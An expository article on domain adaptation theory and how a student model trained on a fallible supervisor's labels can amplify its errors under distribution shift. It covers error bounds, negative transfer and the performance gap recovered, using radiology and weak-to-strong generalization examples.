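# When a student model amplifies its supervisor's errors under distribution shift: what domain adaptation theory predicts

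## Distribution shift and the basic error bound

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Domain adaptation theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, puts upper limits on the additional error this difference can cause. The theory usually assumes that the training labels are correct. In many projects, however, a fallible person or a weaker model supplies the labels, and the shift can then increase the errors of both the labeler and the model trained on those labels.

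Suppose a hospital buys an MRI scanner from a new manufacturer. A radiologist who has spent years reading images from the old scanner labels a few thousand images from the new one, and engineers train a model on those labels. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, use a new scanner as a standard example of distribution shift, because configuration, calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol all affect the images. The radiologist will misread some of the new images, and the model has little besides the labels to learn from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to replicate the radiologists' way of outlining, which may differ from the true anatomy. When does such a model read the new images less accurately than the radiologist?

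The radiologist is the supervisor, w, and the model is the student, s. The supervisor learned from a distribution P (the old scanner's images) and labels inputs from a distribution Q (the new scanner's images). The student then works on a distribution T, which may be Q or another distribution, such as images from a third hospital. The error ε_Q(s) is the share of inputs from Q on which the student is wrong, and ε_Q(s,w) is the share on which the student and supervisor disagree, regardless of which is right.

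Amplification means that the student's error on a distribution exceeds the supervisor's error on the same distribution. Degradation means that the student's error in use, ε_T(s), exceeds its error on the distribution it trained on, ε_Q(s). Either can happen without the other. Suppose the radiologist errs on 10% of Q and 20% of T. A model that errs on 8% of Q and 15% of T has degraded, but it still errs less than the radiologist on both distributions. A model that errs on 14% of both has amplified the radiologist's errors on Q but has not degraded.

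Degradation is easy to find in practice. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue on images from one manufacturer, Hologic, using labels from a commercial program called Volpara. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random dense case above a random non-dense one (0.5 is guessing). The model reached 0.98 on fresh Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on General Electric images. Hologic and Siemens machines share a detector type, which may explain why the model did better on Siemens images than on General Electric ones, though the study did not establish the cause. The study also treats Volpara's output as the truth, so its figures measure only degradation. Measuring amplification also requires knowing the supervisor's own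 error.

Distribution shift can also make the supervisor less accurate. In the reader study *PB.23*, three experienced mammography readers searched the same cases for cancers after researchers had converted the images to look as if they came from other detectors. Their AUC for calcification clusters fell from 0.750 to 0.648. Hickman and colleagues note that image processing seems to affect radiologists less than it affects AI. If that holds generally, a shift that affects both will tend to make the model less accurate than the radiologist, even if they were equally accurate before.

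The same pattern appears when the supervisor is a model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that under shift the strong model often does worse than its weak supervisors, which means it amplifies their errors. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports degradation in reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Reward models trained on weak labels often came close to those trained on correct labels when the test data came from the same dataset, but they were fragile on other preference datasets.

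### Kinds of shift

The source is the distribution that supplies the labelled data, and the target is the distribution where the model has to work. How much harm a shift between them can do, and whether it can be repaired, depends on what changes.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. In oversight, for example, human graders might mark mostly short answers, and the student might then grade mostly long ones by the same standard. The classical correction is importance weighting, which weights each training example by how much more common it is in the target than in the source, but this method is fragile. In an example from Kouw and Loog, the source and target both follow bell curves with the same centre, and the source has variance 1. Once the target's variance passes 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, and a single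 example with a huge weight can dominate the training.

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a monitor might train on transcripts of which half contain sabotage, then be used in a deployment where one in a hundred does. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of sabotage transcripts and 10% of honest ones, both in training and in deployment. A transcript with the sign is sabotage with probability 0.9 in training, but only about 0.08 in deployment. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate the problem with medicine, where diseases cause symptoms and an outbreak changes how many people are ill but not the symptoms of the illness. They show how to estimate the new label frequencies from a model's predictions on unlabelled target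 data, even when the model is inaccurate, provided its confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each label for each true label) is invertible.

Conditional shift changes the correct label for the same input. A company tightens its policy on medical advice, say, and an answer that the training data marked as acceptable now counts as a violation. Kouw and Loog, who call this concept shift, regard adaptation as impossible here without labelled target data. Castro and colleagues discuss the version in which hospitals use different grading scales, and the remedy they can offer is to recalibrate the labels or annotate part of the data again. (The names are not uniform. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in how a disease looks and "concept shift" for a change in the labels, which it ranks as the most severe form.)

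A support gap exists when the student meets inputs of a kind that never appeared among the labelled ones. For example, people might label short proofs they can check, and the student then has to judge longer ones. Importance weighting fails here because there are no training examples of that kind to reweight. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, call the missing condition sufficient support, which requires every input that can occur in the target to have at least some minimum density in the source. A new scanner that only shifts the typical contrast probably meets this condition, but one that adds an artefact no earlier image contained does not.

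### The first bound

The standard error bounds come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function f that gives the correct label for each input. There is a source domain S (a capital letter, unrelated to the student s) and a target domain T. For the radiologist the source is P and the target is Q; for the model trained on the radiologist's labels the source is Q and the target is T. Labels are binary, and h stands for any model. Theorem 1 then reads:

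ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S,T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| }

The first term on the right is the model's error on the source. The second, d₁, is the L1 distance between the two input distributions. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T assign to the same set of inputs, which makes it twice the total variation distance. The third term is the average gap between the two labelling functions, measured on the source inputs or the target inputs, whichever is smaller. The proof first keeps the source inputs and replaces the source's labels with the target's, which raises the error by at most the average labelling gap on the source inputs. It then keeps the target's labels and replaces the source inputs with the target's, which raises the error by at most d₁.

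The third term is zero under pure covariate shift. With a support gap, some target inputs never occur in the source, so the source data do not determine f_S at those inputs. An average over target inputs can then take arbitrary values, and no sample can determine it, as Chen and Xia (2026) show for a closely related bound in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. One could argue that the term still has a definite value, because a proof is valid or invalid whether or not anyone has labelled proofs of that length, but there would still be no way to measure it. Chen and Xia address the problem by pairing each source input with nearby target inputs and comparing the labels within each pair.

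Ben-David and colleagues replace d₁ because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also too strict, since it takes the worst case over every measurable set of inputs, including sets that have no bearing on what any model could get wrong. If the new scanner prints a different serial number in the corner of each image, the two sets of images never coincide. d₁ then reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound allows any error, even if the serial number is harmless because no model under consideration can read that corner.

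### A divergence tied to the model class

The replacement looks only at differences that could matter to the models in some class H, for example all linear classifiers on a given set of features. It takes two models h and h′ from H, asks how often they disagree on the source and how often on the target, and searches for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most:

d(S,T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of | Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′] |

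This is the HΔH-divergence, which ranges from 0 to 2 and never exceeds d₁. (Some papers drop the factor of 2, which also removes the ½ from the theorem below.) Work on shift still favours it for the reasons Ben-David and colleagues gave. For example, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) prefers it to total variation because it is tighter and can be estimated from unlabelled samples alone.

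The other new quantity is the joint error λ, the lowest sum ε_S(g) + ε_T(g) that any single model g in H can reach. It is small when one model could serve both domains. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, Theorem 2 holds for every h in H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

Suppose the model errs on 5% of source images, and the pair of models whose disagreement rate changes most between source and target disagrees on 4% of source images and 24% of target images. Then d is twice the difference, or 0.40. If the best joint model has an error of 1% on the source and 2% on the target, λ is 0.03, and the target error cannot exceed 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03, or 28%. The actual target error may be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case.

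The proof needs only the triangle inequality for classification error. If models a and b give different answers on some input, any third model c must differ from at least one of them there. So the rate at which a and b disagree is at most the rate for a and c plus the rate for c and b. The correct labels can take the place of any of the three models.

On the target distribution, the error of h is at most the error of the best joint model g plus the rate at which h and g disagree.

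The largest change in disagreement between the source and target domains, for any pair of hypotheses in H, is ½ d. Since h and g both belong to H, their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d.

The rate at which h and g disagree on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there, by the triangle inequality with the correct labels as the third point.

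Adding up leaves the source error of h, the ½ d, and the errors of g on both domains, which together make λ.

The argument does not depend on how h was produced. It holds for a model trained on correct labels, one that imitates a supervisor, or one picked at random from H. In every case, ε_S(h) measures error against the correct labels.

Different kinds of shift affect different terms in the bound. Covariate shift affects d. Conditional shift raises λ but doesn't change d, which depends only on the inputs. In the extreme case, where the inputs stay the same and every label flips, d is 0 but λ is 1, because a model gets wrong on one domain whatever it gets right on the other. Label shift can raise d because it changes the mix of inputs, and it can also raise λ where inputs are ambiguous.

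The bound handles support gaps, where the source does not cover part of the target, less well. Ben-David and colleagues note that a gap makes d large only where models in the class can disagree on the unfamiliar inputs. Johansson and colleagues object that the distance between domains can be a poor guide to whether the labelled data are enough to solve the problem. They construct one problem in which the source covers the whole target and the labelled data are enough, and another with a clear gap in which the labelled data are not enough. A common measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is smaller for the problem with the gap.

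### What one can estimate

We can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs (tagged 0) from target inputs (tagged 1). If its error rate is e on equally large samples from the two domains, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5), 1.2 when it errs a fifth of the time (e = 0.2), and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly (e = 0).

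Sampling error aside, this estimate gives a lower limit on d, but the theorem needs an upper limit. Strictly, the classifier should be the best one from the class of all disagreements between pairs of models in H, which is usually richer than H itself. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear models, so in practice one trains an ordinary classifier from H. If that classifier fails to separate the two domains, this is only weak evidence that d is small, although separating them easily is good evidence that d is large.

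In experiments by Ben-David and colleagues, the estimate was a good guide to which source is better. They classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. The sources that a linear classifier could more easily tell apart from clothing also gave higher error on clothing. But the bound was useless as a numerical limit on error, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. Large neural networks make this problem worse because they can tell most datasets apart.

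No comparable trick exists for λ. Its definition includes the error of g on the target, measured against correct target labels, and source labels can replace those only if we assume that the two labelling functions are related. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews, on the reasonable ground that praise and complaints use many of the same words whatever the product. Most later theory has a similar difficulty. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

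Making the two domains look alike cannot shrink λ either. In this popular strategy, the model learns features whose distribution is the same on source and target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book that still introduces the subject with Theorem 2, stresses that such alignment cannot make the target error small if the best shared model is bad.

Johansson and colleagues give a small example in which λ can be large without source labels or unlabelled data revealing it. Inputs are points in a square, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Source points lie only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points lie only in the other two. On the source, the points in the upper half are also the points in the left half, so a model that uses only vertical position and a model that uses only horizontal position can both reach zero error. Each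 position also has the same distribution of values on source and target, so d is 0 for both classes of model. But λ is 0 for the vertical class and 1 for the horizontal class, and the horizontal model with zero source error is wrong on every target point. One correct target label would be enough to choose between the two models, but more unlabelled data would not help.

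## The bound for a student trained on a supervisor's labels

The bounds so far start from a model's error on the source, measured against correct labels. A student learns from the supervisor's labels instead, so training reduces its disagreement with the supervisor, ε_Q(s,w). This disagreement can reach zero while the student is still wrong on every input the supervisor got wrong.

Theorem 1 covers this case as it stands, because it does not matter where a domain's labelling function comes from. Take inputs from Q with the supervisor's labels w as the source, and the same inputs with their correct labels f as the target. The two sets of inputs are identical, so d₁ is zero. The labelling gap is the average of |w − f| over Q, which is the supervisor's error. That leaves

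ε_Q(s) ≤ ε_Q(s,w) + ε_Q(w)

Imperfect supervision is a conditional shift, since the same input has one label in training and another in the test. A radiologist who misreads 10% of the images has the same effect on the bound as a hospital whose grading scale differs on 10% of them. If the student then works on T, the theorem gives

ε_T(s) ≤ ε_Q(s,w) + d₁(Q,T) + min{ ε_Q(w), ε_T(w) }

The bound includes only the smaller of the supervisor's two errors, even if the supervisor is much worse on T. It still holds because d₁ is large enough to cover the difference between the two errors.

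Unlabelled data cannot reveal a bad supervisor, just as it cannot reveal any other conditional shift. The bound in *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation under Noisy Environments* (2020) has the same limitation, because wrong labels, unlike corrupted inputs, do not change the distance between source and target. When both kinds of noise are heavy, the joint error λ grows until the bound is uninformative.

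More labels from the same supervisor may not help, because its errors are often systematic. Most methods for learning from noisy labels assume that every input is more likely to receive its correct label than any other. In *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove that this assumption fails when a model labels data from a shifted distribution. In their example, each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cluster, and the shift moves both clusters in the same direction while the supervisor keeps its old boundary. Some inputs of one class now lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and the supervisor mislabels them almost every time. With 1,000 input dimensions, their condition for a region where the supervisor has a 99% error rate is met once the shift exceeds about 0.5% of the distance between the cluster centres, although the region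 may contain very few inputs when the shift is that small. Loss functions designed to tolerate noise do not solve the problem, because the model that best fits the noisy labels is also almost always wrong in that region.

### Two shifts in a row

The supervisor's error on Q is usually unknown too, because w learned from P. Theorem 2 and the triangle inequality connect its error on P to the student's error in use:

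ε_T(s) ≤ ε_Q(s) + ½ d(Q,T) + λ_QT

ε_Q(s) ≤ ε_Q(s,w) + ε_Q(w)

ε_Q(w) ≤ ε_P(w) + ½ d(P,Q) + λ_PQ

The top line takes the student from Q to T, the middle one replaces the correct labels with the supervisor's, and the bottom one takes the supervisor from P to Q. Substituting each line into the one above it gives the chained bound:

ε_T(s) ≤ ε_P(w) + ε_Q(s,w) + ½ d(P,Q) + ½ d(Q,T) + λ_PQ + λ_QT

The supervisor and the student both have to belong to H. If the supervisor is a smaller model than the student, the step from P to Q can use the smaller model's class. This may lower d(P,Q) and cannot raise it, though it may raise λ_PQ. If the supervisor is a person, that step needs a class containing the person's judgements, and nobody knows what that class is.

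Suppose the radiologist errs on 8% of the old scanner's images, and the model disagrees with the radiologist on 6% of the new scanner's images. The change of scanner is mild, with ½ d(P,Q) = 0.05 and λ_PQ = 0.02. The move to a third hospital is harder, with ½ d(Q,T) = 0.20 and λ_QT = 0.04. Then

ε_T(s) ≤ 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.45

Guessing would give 0.50, so the guarantee is weak, and the largest part of it comes from the shift after training.

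The same steps without the imitation term bound the radiologist's error at the third hospital by 0.39. The student's limit is always higher than the supervisor's by ε_Q(s,w). An upper bound only rules out errors above it, so this gap does not imply that imperfect imitation amplifies the supervisor's errors. A student error of 0.05 and a radiologist error of 0.30 satisfy both limits, as do a student error of 0.40 and a radiologist error of 0.10. The student's error could reach 0.45 only if every inequality were tight at once. Among other things, the student would have to depart from the radiologist only on images the radiologist had read correctly.

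Comparing the two models directly gives a more useful limit. Two models' error rates cannot differ by more than the rate at which they disagree, and that rate changes by at most ½ d between distributions, as in the proof of Theorem 2 by Ben-David and colleagues. So

|ε_T(s) − ε_T(w)| ≤ ε_T(s,w) ≤ ε_Q(s,w) + ½ d(Q,T)

In the example, the student's error at the third hospital is within 0.26 of the radiologist's. The bound includes neither λ nor the supervisor's own shift from P to Q, because it doesn't involve the correct labels. A shift before labelling can make the supervisor less accurate, but it doesn't change this limit on how far the student can be from the supervisor. Only imperfect imitation and the shift after training can increase the limit.

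In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar two-sided limit for the loss usually used to train language models. The student's loss differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. They point out that training, by minimising this disagreement, also limits how far the student can improve on the supervisor. In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a family of losses.

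Proving that a student must do badly takes stronger assumptions. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, model the strong model as a mixture of linear functions, one for each "concept", such as a persona. The supervisor has the right concept but a biased version of its function. The student fits the supervisor's labels while a penalty of strength η pulls it towards the original strong model. Its expected squared error is then at least

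[1/(1+η)]² · (supervisor's squared bias) + [η/(1+η)]² · (original model's squared bias)

plus a term that is never negative. With η = 0 the student takes on the supervisor's whole squared bias. With η = 1 it keeps at least a quarter of each. The student may still beat its supervisor in this model, but if both biases are above zero, no choice of η and no number of additional weak labels removes the error. The result depends on the linear setting. Yi and colleagues' clusters, for example, are well separated, and there a student can undo many of the supervisor's mistakes.

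### When disagreement becomes amplification

With two possible labels, the difference between student and supervisor has an exact form. Let D be the share of inputs from T on which they disagree, and ρ the share of those disagreements on which the supervisor is wrong. Then

ε_T(s) − ε_T(w) = D(1 − 2ρ)

Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs cancel. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student corrects the supervisor on a share Dρ of all inputs and adds a new mistake on a share D(1 − ρ), and subtracting the corrections from the new mistakes gives the identity. (With more than two labels, they can also disagree and both be wrong. Those inputs cancel as well, so one has to count corrections and new mistakes separately.)

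Suppose the model and the radiologist disagree on 12% of the images (D = 0.12), and the radiologist is wrong in 30% of those cases (ρ = 0.3). The model corrects the radiologist on 3.6% of all images and makes new errors on 8.4%, so its error rate is 0.12 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.048 higher than the radiologist's. The model amplifies the radiologist's errors when D is above zero and ρ is below one half.

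The share of a student's departures that correct its supervisor can fall below one half even if the student is more likely to depart from a wrong label than from a correct one. Say the radiologist in this example errs on 20% of the images. The model departs from 18% of the radiologist's wrong readings (3.6 out of 20) and only 10.5% of the correct ones (8.4 out of 80). It still makes more errors than the radiologist, because there are four times as many correct readings as wrong ones. To break even, the model must be four times as likely to depart from a wrong reading as from a correct one. Against a radiologist who errs on 5% of the images, the ratio rises to 19.

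If the student's departures from the supervisor's labels are unrelated to whether those labels are right, ρ equals the supervisor's error rate. Random copying mistakes therefore amplify the errors of any supervisor that is right more than half the time.

If the student agrees with its supervisor on every input in T, D is zero and the student neither amplifies nor corrects the supervisor's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that a student that agrees with its supervisor on every test input has exactly the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement on Q is not enough, because a student that copies the supervisor on all of Q can still differ from it on T by up to ½ d(Q,T).

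How long the student trains affects both D and ρ. Yi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with fewer than half of its labels wrong classifies most of the mislabelled examples correctly at some point early in training, provided the clusters are tight. With longer training it memorises the wrong labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports the same sequence for a small image network taught by a weaker one. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero test error while it still disagrees with many of the training labels, but if it trains until it fits every label, its error rises back to about the supervisor's. With less data, fitting every label can either turn out well or degrade the student's performance. On Q, then, long training on a large dataset moves the student towards the supervisor's error rate. Amplification can happen mostly with small datasets and on inputs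 the student did not train on.

D is easier to measure than ρ. Measuring D requires only both models' answers on inputs from T, without any correct labels, and the student's error rate on T can exceed the supervisor's by at most D. Estimating ρ requires correct labels, but only for a sample of the disagreements. If experts check 100 of them and find the supervisor wrong in 30, the sampling error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to conclude that the student is amplifying the supervisor's errors. Both measurements require that the supervisor is still available to label inputs from T, and estimating ρ also requires someone who can tell which model is right.

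### Negative transfer

A student can beat its supervisor and still be worse off for having trained on the supervisor's labels. Research on transfer learning calls this negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it for a particular learning algorithm A. Let A(S,T) be the model that A produces from source and target data together, and A(∅,T) the model it produces from the target data alone. The negative transfer gap is

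ε_T(A(S,T)) − ε_T(A(∅,T))

and negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. For a student, the supervisor's labels are the source data.

Wang and colleagues show that the obvious alternatives to using the same algorithm on both sides fail. Comparing the best algorithm that uses source data with the best one that does not would never show harm, because an algorithm given source data can ignore it. Comparing A with the best target-only algorithm would show harm even when A is just a poor algorithm and the source data had no effect.

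They trace negative transfer to the difference between source and target (inputs and labels together), the amount of labelled target data and the choice of algorithm. Their main experiments classify photographs of 31 kinds of object, with product pictures from Amazon as the source and photographs from an SLR camera as the target. To control the difference between the domains, they distorted a share of the source images with rotations, noise or flips, and separately gave the same share of source images a random label. The algorithm was DANN, which aligns the features of the two domains. These are the gaps, in percentage points of accuracy, with positive numbers showing negative transfer:

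| Share of target training images with labels | No source data perturbed | 30% perturbed | 70% perturbed | 90% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

The top row is negative throughout because the baseline is so low. With no labelled target data, the target-only model scores about 2.5%, no better than guessing among 31 classes, so even badly damaged source data improve on it. With half of the target images labelled, the target-only model scores about 89%, and even the undamaged Amazon pictures make it worse. Whether a source is harmful therefore depends a good deal on how well the learner does without it.

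Random labels seem to have done more harm than distorted images. Wang and colleagues tested transfer between webcam and SLR photographs, which are very similar. When they distorted every source image but left the labels correct, the gap stayed between −6.2 and −8.0 for three algorithms, with 30% of the target images labelled. When 90% of the source images had distortions and 90% had random labels, DANN's gap on the same pair was +8.2. This fits the view of wrong labels as a conditional shift, but one pair of similar domains is weak evidence that covariate shift alone is safe.

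The average gap also depended on the algorithm. Across eight tasks with 70% perturbation and few target labels, the six deep methods ranged from +4.4 for ADDA, another method that aligns features, to −2.7 for GTA, which also generates images. Wang and colleagues suspect that methods that match the two domains better also transfer more of the source's flaws. Their remedy weights each source example by how plausible its combination of input and label would be in the target, and it moved DANN's average gap from +3.0 to −7.4. But the remedy relies on correct target labels, which a student trained only on a supervisor's labels doesn't have. Without any correct target labels, the remedy improved accuracy on the Amazon task by only 0.1 points on average.

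Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture of source and target labels. Giving the target examples weight α multiplies the divergence and λ terms by 1 − α, and the best weighting gives a bound at least as tight as training on the target alone. The actual error can still go up, because the guarantee applies only to the bound.

In *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) use Theorem 2 to identify the causes of negative transfer: the divergence between domains, the transfer algorithm, and the quality of the source and target data. They count a badly fitted source model as poor source data. They recommend estimating how similar the domains are and not transferring if the similarity is low. The theorem is a reasonable checklist for this purpose, but it cannot be used to predict whether negative transfer will occur, because it has no term for what the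 learner would achieve without the source. Zhang and colleagues also note that the gap cannot be computed without labelled target data.

### What changes with pretrained models

A large pretrained model is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one. It can often do a task reasonably well without labels for that task, so training on new labels has to improve on a higher baseline.

*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) finds this pattern in language models fine-tuned on translated examples of textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Stronger models gained less from the translated examples, and the strongest got worse on other test sets. After fine-tuning, three of them labelled 59% to 75% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. Possibly a weak model learns a usable rule from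 the examples, while a strong one loses a distinction it could already make. Part of this comparison had only two models per architecture, so the study gives an ordering of these particular models, not an estimate of a general relationship.

Fine-tuning can harm small models too, and size alone does not seem to predict which models it harms. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) argues that language models with under a billion parameters have little spare capacity, so fine-tuning overwrites things they need and often leaves them scoring lower than before. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) fine-tuned models on a task in one language and tested them on the same task in others. The transfer helped on average, but 7.1% of cases lost at least one percentage point, and medium-sized models were harmed slightly more often than small or large ones.

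The breadth of the training tasks may matter more. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) trained a network to edit the actions of a frozen, pretrained robot policy. After training on two tasks, the edited policy succeeded on those tasks 87% of the time, up from 18%, but its success rate on 18 other tasks fell from 23.00% to 5.44%. On those other tasks, the edits turned failure into success in 4.1% of attempts and success into failure in 21.6%. The disagreement identity applies here with the original policy as the supervisor. The outcomes differ on 25.7% of attempts, and the original policy fails in only 16% of those. Another editing method lost only 3.5 points after the same training. For every method tested, increasing the number of training tasks from 2 to 16 and then to 112 led the edits to turn more failures into successes and fewer successes into failures.

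Part of the damage comes from tasks sharing components inside the model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned three language models on one task and tested them on a very different one, such as translation after sentiment analysis. Performance on the second task generally fell, and it fell further when the two tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning made the drop smaller.

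More pretraining can make a model more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it was more than 2% worse on several benchmarks. In smaller models, they found that the same change to the weights, even random noise, does more damage after longer pretraining. They did not find that longer pretraining hurt the fine-tuned model in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect may appear later in larger models or not at all.

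These experiments mostly used correct labels or true measures of success, so they show the harm from fine-tuning itself, without any added by a supervisor's mistakes. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) tests a case closer to a bad supervisor, with source models trained on image labels of which 80% were flipped. Most transfer methods that used these models performed almost at random on the target, while the proposed method stayed close to the level of training without transfer. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) proves that even a well-trained source model can harm the target task when source and target share only a weak signal, because the model's large weights amplify the target's noise more than the shared signal.

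### Three comparisons and the performance gap recovered

"The student did worse" can mean three things, depending on the comparison. A student that does worse than its supervisor has amplified the supervisor's errors. One that does worse than the same model without the supervisor's labels shows negative transfer. One that does worse than the same model trained on correct labels shows only the loss in performance from imperfect labels. This loss is normal, and the student can still be very useful.

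Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the test inputs. The strong model gets 78% when only prompted, 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 90% after training on correct ones. There is no amplification, since the trained model is still more accurate than its supervisor. But training on the supervisor's labels lowers the model's accuracy by three points, which is negative transfer, and leaves it 15 points below what it reaches with correct labels.

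Burns and colleagues summarise such results with the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. In the example, PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's labels worked as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor. As long as the ceiling is above the supervisor, a negative PGR means that the student amplified the supervisor's errors, and the further PGR is below 1, the more the imperfect labels hurt the student's accuracy. PGR doesn't depend on the prompted model's score of 78%. If that score were 50%, PGR would still be 0.25, even though the labels would have taught the model a great deal.

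For two labels, the identity implies that PGR equals D(2ρ − 1) divided by the difference between the supervisor's error and the ceiling's. If the radiologist errs on 20% of cases and a model trained on correct labels would err on 8%, the student from the earlier example, which is 4.8 points worse than the radiologist, has a PGR of −0.4. Negative values also occur in practice. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports −10.76% for one training method on a set of yes/no questions, and Jeon and colleagues found that students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. The size of a negative PGR can be misleading, though. If the supervisor is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 81%, a student that is 79.5% accurate has a PGR of −0.5, which is lower than the earlier student's −0.4 even though this student is only half a point worse than its supervisor.

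*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses a similar ratio with a different baseline, the model's score with no training. Its "supervision gap recovered" is the gain over that baseline from training on easy examples, divided by the gain from training on hard ones. In the example above, with the supervisor's labels in place of the easy examples, this ratio is (75 − 78)/(90 − 78), or −0.25, while the earlier ratio is +0.25.

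Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the harm that PGR leaves out. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers that a weaker model, Falcon-7B, had written in the style of a pirate. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 lists several, while the fine-tuned model replies in pirate style and gives none. This single example shows that a student can lose an ability of its own when it copies its supervisor's style. As an alternative, they show the strong model some of the pirate answers in its prompt and have it write new training answers itself. In one case, Falcon-7B had credited John Wayne with a role that Paul Newman played, and the rewritten answer kept the pirate style but named Newman.

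The baseline without the supervisor's labels is also the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on how one gets answers from a model that hasn't been trained on them. Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method in which a pretrained model labels the data itself, searching for labels that are consistent and that it can predict from one another. On the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written, human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. The model reached about 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct ones, and did worse when prompted with the annotators' labels. By Wang and colleagues' definition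 this is not quite negative transfer, because the self-labelling method is a different algorithm rather than the same one without the human labels. The simplest baseline, prompting the model with no examples, was often no better than guessing on the three standard benchmarks in the same study, so almost any labels would look helpful by comparison.

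## Inputs that look alike but need different labels: a constructed case

Unlabelled data give some idea of the divergence d but none of the joint error λ. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show why this matters by constructing an example where d is almost zero, yet a model that makes no mistakes on the source can be wrong on the entire target.

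The inputs are points on the line from 0 to 1, a small distance ξ apart. Source points lie at the odd multiples of ξ (ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on) and all have the label 0. Target points lie at the even multiples (0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on) and all have the label 1. Each domain has N equally likely points. The class H consists of threshold models, each of which labels every point below its cut-off t as 1 and every other point as 0.

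For each domain alone, some threshold makes no errors. A threshold at 0 labels every point 0, which is correct for the source, and a threshold at 1 labels every point 1, which is correct for the target.

Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. Source and target points alternate, so the stretch between two cut-offs contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. Their disagreement rates on the two domains therefore differ by at most 1/N, and d = 2/N.

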